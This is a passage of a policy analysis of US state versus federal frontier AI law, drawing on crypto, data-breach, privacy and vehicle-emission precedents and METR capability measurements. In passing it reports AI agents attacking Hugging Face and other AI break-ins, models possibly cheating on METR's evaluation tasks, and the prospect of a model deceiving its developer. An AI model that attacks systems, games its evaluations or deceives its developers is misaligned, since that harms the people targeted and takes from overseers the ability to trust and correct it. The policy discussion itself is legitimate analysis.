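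| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Private verifiers; government can block models; no binding standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Federal approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Government testing and standards, liability, limits on pace | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft |

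### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Every bill in the table that is still pending expires on January 3, so the MONITOR Act had about a month left when Schiff introduced it. Its practical purpose is to set terms for the next Congress, where Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Another moratorium without federal duties now has very little chance of passing.

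A strong federal law isn't assured either. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so any law will need Republican support. Preemption is their obvious demand. The missing preemption clauses may therefore be an opening position, and the July FRONTIER Act is a reasonable guess at what a compromise would look like. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, predicts that the patchwork will survive the election but argues that a federal standard has become possible.

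Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Illinois has the strictest state law, but its audit requirement does not start until 2028. The federal demand comes sooner, but no statute backs it, so a later president could drop it as easily as this one made it.

### Who wants what

Large developers have mostly wanted one national standard, but they have changed their minds about what it should contain. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the 2025 moratorium as too blunt, and the company supported SB 53 before drafting a bill that would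 displace some state laws. A lab can consistently support a state law and still want a national standard. If it already publishes a safety framework, it has little to lose from a law requiring one, and it gains if its rivals must do the same. It still has reason to fear what a tenth or twentieth state might add.

Safety groups object more to a federal law that bars stricter state rules than to federal rules themselves. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July bill comes much closer to passing that test than the June draft, and the moratorium fails it completely.

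Governors' views on state AI regulation do not strictly follow party lines. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress in June 2025 to drop the moratorium. Their opposition helps explain why it lost 99 to 1 despite White House support. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, kept arguing for state authority after Trump's order. Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom and Hochul signed frontier laws and wanted other states to follow their text. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's 2024 law but wrote in an accompanying letter that the federal government was better placed to write such rules.

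AI companies and investors have copied the crypto industry's approach to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It called for national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Fairshake, the crypto industry's political committee. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

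Unlike Fairshake, which had no rival of comparable size, Leading the Future faces organized opposition. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Carson also helps lead that effort, so his criticism of preemption is also a campaign position. With money on both sides, a senator who votes for AI regulation risks less than one who opposed the crypto industry in 2024. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed the midterm total.

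### Are state laws driving federal action?

State activity has at different times created pressure to pass a federal law and pressure to eliminate state laws without replacing them with a federal one. Until early 2026, the pressure to eliminate state laws was stronger. The moratorium contained no federal duties, and the December order relied on lawsuits and threats while promising recommendations for a national framework. Since then, every major proposal has included duties for developers.

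The state laws don't explain that turn very well. California's had been in force since January, and its cost to developers was small. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The model's hacking abilities alarmed administration officials who had mostly dismissed such worries until then. AI break-ins followed in the summer. Congress passed its stablecoin law well after FTX collapsed, whereas the AI bills came within months of these events. None of those bills has passed, though, so the comparison so far is between an enacted law and proposed ones.

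States influenced what the bills contain, as they had with stablecoins. The July FRONTIER Act uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, their idea of a published framework and the wording of New York's filing duty.

Automakers asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania threatened to join California. AI developers face similar but weaker pressure, because New York and Illinois passed nearly the same law as California. If a fourth state required a specific safety test or a license, labs would have a much stronger reason to want Congress to act quickly, and less reason to be particular about what the federal law demanded.

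### Could Congress certify state AI regimes?

The stablecoin law lets a state keep supervising smaller issuers if federal officials certify that its rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. The published summaries of the AI bills describe no such arrangement. The June and July proposals would let state attorneys general enforce a federal standard, but would not let a state write or run an equivalent one. The three newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but do not address whether other states should accept one state's supervision as sufficient.

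An AI version might start with the duties in the July bill. A state would apply to the Commerce Department, which would compare its law with the federal one. California and New York would fail at first because the bill requires annual audits and they don't. Illinois would come closest. If it were certified, a lab that chose Illinois as its supervisor would file one framework, pay one fee and undergo one audit, and every other state would have to accept the results. California and New York would then have a reason to add audits, so certification could strengthen the weaker laws as well as reduce duplicate work.

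Other parts of the stablecoin law would work badly for AI. Congress left small issuers to the states and put large ones under federal supervision, reasoning that a large coin's failure would spread. All frontier developers are large by that reasoning, and a small lab with a dangerous model could do as much harm as a large one. A size limit would also leave states with the companies least able to pay for supervision. The clause that lets an experienced state keep supervising a large issuer would make more sense, but no state has much experience supervising AI labs.

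Certification could also lead states to compete for labs again by promising lenient supervision. Under the present laws, a lab gains nothing by moving to Texas, because New York's duties apply to its models wherever the lab is based. If one state's approval counted everywhere, a lab could gain by choosing a lenient state. Federal reviewers can compare the wording of two statutes fairly easily, but they would find it harder to notice that one state's examiners ask fewer questions. A single lax state could then let a dangerous model reach the whole country.

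Congress could limit that risk by certifying states only to collect reports and inspect labs, while the federal government decides whether to block a model. A state would then add a second set of investigators without gaining the power to approve a model. The Clean Air Act offers another design. It lets California seek permission to set stricter car standards, and other states may adopt either California's standards or the federal ones. A similar law for AI would limit the country to two sets of rules and still let one state act when Congress does not.

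## Where does the comparison break down?

Experience with crypto regulation can guide AI policy only where the same causes apply. Frontier AI differs from crypto in how many companies there are, who suffers when one fails, whether money can repair the damage, how experienced the regulators are, and how fast the technology changes.

### A handful of companies

New York had licensed about 40 crypto companies by May 2026, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies that build frontier AI systems. A state could therefore watch each AI company far more closely. DFS must examine every BitLicense holder at least once every two years, which for 40 companies means about 20 examinations a year. With the same number of examinations, a state could examine each frontier lab two to four times a year. The small number of labs also weakens the prediction that a patchwork of state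 laws will drive out start-ups, because hardly any start-ups train frontier models.

The case for having many state regulators is also weaker for AI than for crypto. Crypto companies were scattered, so New Jersey could investigate BlockFi while Texas looked into FTX, but fifty states examining AI labs would all be studying the same few companies. A second examiner might notice what the first one missed, but a fiftieth would add very little. Sharing examinations therefore makes even more sense for AI than it did for money transmitters.

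The number of companies that AI regulators need to watch may not stay small. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and math although it was far smaller. They think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as today's state laws. If small companies learn to build dangerous models cheaply, AI regulators will face a crowded industry, as crypto regulators do, and the revenue and computing thresholds will exempt many of the companies building them.

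### One strict state and one lenient one

When a crypto exchange fails, the losses fall mostly on its customers. New York kept FTX US out, so New Yorkers had no accounts there when it failed. A severe AI accident could harm people who have never used the model, even in states that banned it.

Suppose the country had only two states, New York and Nevada. New York requires a safeguard that stops a model from helping users make a dangerous virus, and Nevada requires nothing. Without the safeguard, the model creates a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that would spread through both states. If the lab applies the safeguard everywhere, the chance falls to 1%. The table compares this with an exchange that has a 2% chance of failing.

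| What the company does | Yearly risk to New Yorkers | Yearly risk to Nevadans |
|---|---|---|
| The lab adds the safeguard in both states | 1% | 1% |
| The lab adds it only in New York | About 2% | About 2% |
| The lab withdraws from New York | About 2% | About 2% |
| The exchange withdraws from New York | 0% | 2% |

The risk stays near 2% in the second and third rows because an attacker could open an account in Nevada. New York's law therefore protects everyone or almost no one, depending on whether the lab changes its product nationally. The lab will probably do so if maintaining two versions would cost more than it would lose by adding the safeguard in Nevada.

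That cost depends on the kind of rule. Frazier told Congress that a rule on training tends to change the model everyone gets. A filter that blocks certain answers is much easier to switch off outside New York. If New York makes a lab post its safety framework online, people in Nevada can read it too, so the lab doesn't have to decide whether to extend the rule to other states.

Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, objects to one state's AI law having national effects. Under a New York law, Nevadans would live with a model shaped by legislators they never elected, and they might get it later or pay more for it. But the same objection applies if New York does nothing, because New Yorkers then live with a risk that Nevada's legislators chose to allow. Frazier answers that Congress, which both states elect, should decide, and that its silence does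 not entitle a state to act in its place. The case for Congress deciding is persuasive, but barring states from acting in its place would leave both states exposed for as long as Congress fails to agree.

The spillover also distorts states' incentives. In the United States, about 94% of the people New York's safeguard would protect live in other states and can't reward its legislators. Most of the people a bad rule would harm live in other states too. A state may therefore regulate too little or too much, and other states have a reason to wait for New York to regulate.

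Brandeis's condition that a state experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country therefore does not hold for frontier models. The crypto record is a poor basis for predicting that a state can protect its residents by closing its market. It is a much better guide to harms that fall on a product's own users, such as the bad medical advice alleged in the eight states' suits against OpenAI. A court in Iowa could order changes to the chatbot that Iowans use, and they would benefit even if OpenAI changed nothing in Nebraska.

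### Harm that money cannot repair

Gemini Earn's customers waited 18 months for their crypto, but most of them got it back. Much of state financial regulation, including surety bonds, minimum net worth requirements and restitution orders, is based on the assumption that a payment can more or less make up for a customer's loss.

Investigations and settlements served states well in crypto, but they would do little after an epidemic. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that its law uses to define a catastrophe, and no sum would compensate the dead. Enforcement would help more if it came before the accident. This strengthens the case for checking a model before its release, which none of the three state frontier laws requires.

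Deciding how strict that check should be is harder. Suppose a rule cost labs $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people by one in 1,000. It would save an average of ten lives a year at $10 million each, roughly the range US agencies use to judge safety rules. If it cut the chance by only one in 10,000, each life saved would cost $100 million. The rule looks reasonable under the first estimate but far too expensive under the second, and nobody knows which is closer.

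Crypto regulators had better data than AI regulators do because exchanges failed often. Mt. Gox's collapse led to New York's license, and the failures of 2022 showed which custody rules mattered. A state can't wait for several AI catastrophes to learn which rules work, so it has to learn from near misses. The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

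### Examiners and their instruments

New York has had a banking department since 1851, and state examiners were experienced at reading financial companies' books by the time bitcoin appeared. They still failed to stop Prime Trust from spending customers' money. States whose AI offices have few or no specialists will probably do worse at first, so the crypto record overstates how much harm they are likely to catch.

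AI regulation also lacks a settled method of examination. A bank examiner compares what a company owns with what it owes, and a shortfall of $12 million means much the same now as it did in 1990. No single comparison like that shows whether an AI model is safe.

Even specialists need time to measure what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit tests a new model on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated. This normally takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its results for the most capable models were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for them. If a state office spent two years designing its own test, the test could be obsolete by the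 time it was ready.

### How fast the models change

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR staff measure a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then fit a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at each length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

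A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish faster, so it doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might do a "27-hour" task much faster.

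Legislatures move much more slowly than AI capabilities. California's officials must review the definitions in its frontier law once a year, and at METR's rate the time horizon would grow about tenfold between reviews. New York supervised stablecoin issuers under its own rules for three years before Congress borrowed from them, and in three years the time horizon would grow about a thousandfold. Ten years passed between the BitLicense and the first federal crypto law, which is too long to extrapolate the trend, since it would imply growth by a factor of billions.

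ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a rate 10% slower, the horizons would still grow more than 500-fold in three years. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

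A more serious criticism is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check, which real jobs often lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. However, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

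If the time horizon for real work were one thirty-third as long and grew at the same rate, it would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing more slowly than projected, so the lag may be getting longer. That would give regulators more time, but much less than a decade. The gap matters less for cyberattacks, where a program can check whether it has broken in. The time horizon does not measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon or will deceive its developer, so states should not use it as a general measure of danger.

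AI changes so quickly that one of the defenders' main predictions is weaker here, that states will revise their rules based on results and Congress will then build on what worked. By the time a state has results, they may be about models that nobody uses anymore. The pace of change also strengthens Buzbee's argument against federal ceilings, since a single national rule could become outdated just as quickly. Rules that make developers update their own frameworks and laws that let an agency revise the details should both stay useful longer than a test written into a statute.

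### Notices after a data breach

Crypto is only one case, and other patchworks of state law have developed differently. In 2002 California passed the first law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, describes it as the model for other states. Alabama adopted the last of the 50 state laws in 2018. Dempsey says in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that together they form a nationwide rule with variations.

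According to *State Data Breach Notification Laws 2018 in Review* (2019), Colorado and Florida gave companies 30 days to notify people of a breach, Alabama, Arizona and Oregon gave them 45, and Louisiana and South Dakota gave them 60. A company that notified every victim within 30 days would meet all seven deadlines, much as one prompt incident report can satisfy all three frontier AI laws. Differing definitions are harder to reconcile. For example, Hawaii's law covers paper records, but most other states' laws cover only computer data.

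Companies did not always apply the strictest state's law nationwide. In late 2004 the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals had obtained people's records. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. California's law eventually helped victims in other states too, but ChoicePoint notified them only after a public outcry. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive breach law by 2018, and Lewis Brisbois' *The United States of Data Breach Notification* attributes the patchwork of state laws to the lack of a federal one.

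### Consumer privacy

In 2018, California passed the first broad consumer privacy law. About 19 states had one by the end of 2024, but most of them followed Virginia's milder law instead of California's. The laws generally let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, but differ in the details of enforcement and coverage.

Some companies chose to apply California's privacy law everywhere. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the law's main rights to customers across the country. Extending them is fairly cheap once a company has built a page where people can request their data. A company that makes its money selling personal data has far more to lose, so it has a strong reason to limit those rights to states that require them.

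Congress came close to a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 to 2. The bill never reached a floor vote, partly because Californians in Congress objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Stimson Center cites the failure of federal privacy efforts as one reason not to expect a comprehensive AI law soon. Broad support for a federal standard also does not guarantee one, since a dispute over preemption can defeat a bill even when nearly everyone accepts its other terms.

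### Car exhaust

Congress acted much sooner on cars. California ordered its health department to set air standards in 1959 and adopted the country's first vehicle emission rules in the 1960s. When Congress debated overriding state limits in 1967, a California congressman defended an exception for his state by promising the nation "a unique laboratory, with all the resources necessary" to develop pollution controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

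Other states that adopt California's vehicle emissions standards must give carmakers at least two years' notice and copy the standards exactly, which prevents the small additions that multiplied in the money transmission act. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's rules. With California, they accounted for 39.7% of new car registrations.

The strictest state rule sometimes changed cars nationwide. The California Air Resources Board's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* credits the state's rules with prompting carmakers to develop the catalytic converter, and says the average new car nationwide emits over 99% less smog-forming pollution than a car from the 1970s. The agency is praising its own work, and federal standards also tightened over those years. But carmakers sold separate California models for long periods when the extra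 equipment was expensive.

California's electric car rule, by contrast, set a quota. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains that the required electric share of new cars sold in the state was to rise from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035. A carmaker could meet the earlier targets by sending more electric cars to California, without changing what it sold in Texas. Like the filter in the two-state example, such a quota doesn't necessarily protect people in other states.

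The waiver system lasted more than half a century. Federal officials refused only one of over 100 requests, in 2008, and withdrew one waiver, in 2019, which they later restored. In 2025, Congress repealed three waivers, including the one for electric cars. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules with a simple majority in the Senate. According to the opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*, the Environmental Protection Agency first had to reclassify the waivers as "rules", and it tried to do the same with six more in the summer of 2026.

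Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the agency's latest attempt to do so in September. Under an AI law on the same model, a lab could likewise spend two years adapting to California's standard and then see a narrow majority in Congress remove it, unless the law clearly barred Congress from using this expedited procedure.

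### What recurs and what is peculiar to crypto

| | How far states converged | Did firms apply the strictest rule nationally? | Did Congress act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 31 states adopted some version of the money transmission act; few copied the BitLicense | For some company-wide reserve rules; otherwise they could leave a strict state | Only on stablecoins |
| Breach notices | All 50 states, with different deadlines and definitions | Sometimes, partly under public pressure | No comprehensive law by 2018 |
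| Privacy | About 19 states by 2024, mostly on the milder model | Some did by choice | General bills had failed by 2025 |
| Car emissions | 17 states copied some of California's rules exactly | Some technology spread; separate models remained possible | Yes, in 1967, with an exception for California |

In three of the four cases, Congress left most of the subject to the states, and states kept adding their own variations. The exception was car emissions, where Congress forbade such variations. Given that pattern, the three frontier AI laws will probably diverge as more states pass their own, even though they started out nearly identical. Cars were also the only case where each state's rule threatened to change an expensive physical product, which is closer to Frazier's fear about AI training than to anything in today's frontier laws.

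The departures from New York in 2015 look specific to crypto. A small exchange could close its New York accounts and lose few customers, but a carmaker that left California would have lost a large share of its sales. Frontier labs are much more like the carmaker. A company also can't escape a data breach law by moving its office, because the duty depends on where the victims live. The decade-long wait for a license is mainly a crypto problem too, since breach and privacy laws generally let companies operate without prior approval.

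Breach notification laws are probably the closest precedent for the current frontier laws, because both make companies disclose what went wrong and leave them free to operate. Breach notification laws spread slowly, with sixteen years between the first state's law, California's, and the last, Alabama's. If frontier safety laws spread at that pace from 2025, the last state would adopt one in 2041.
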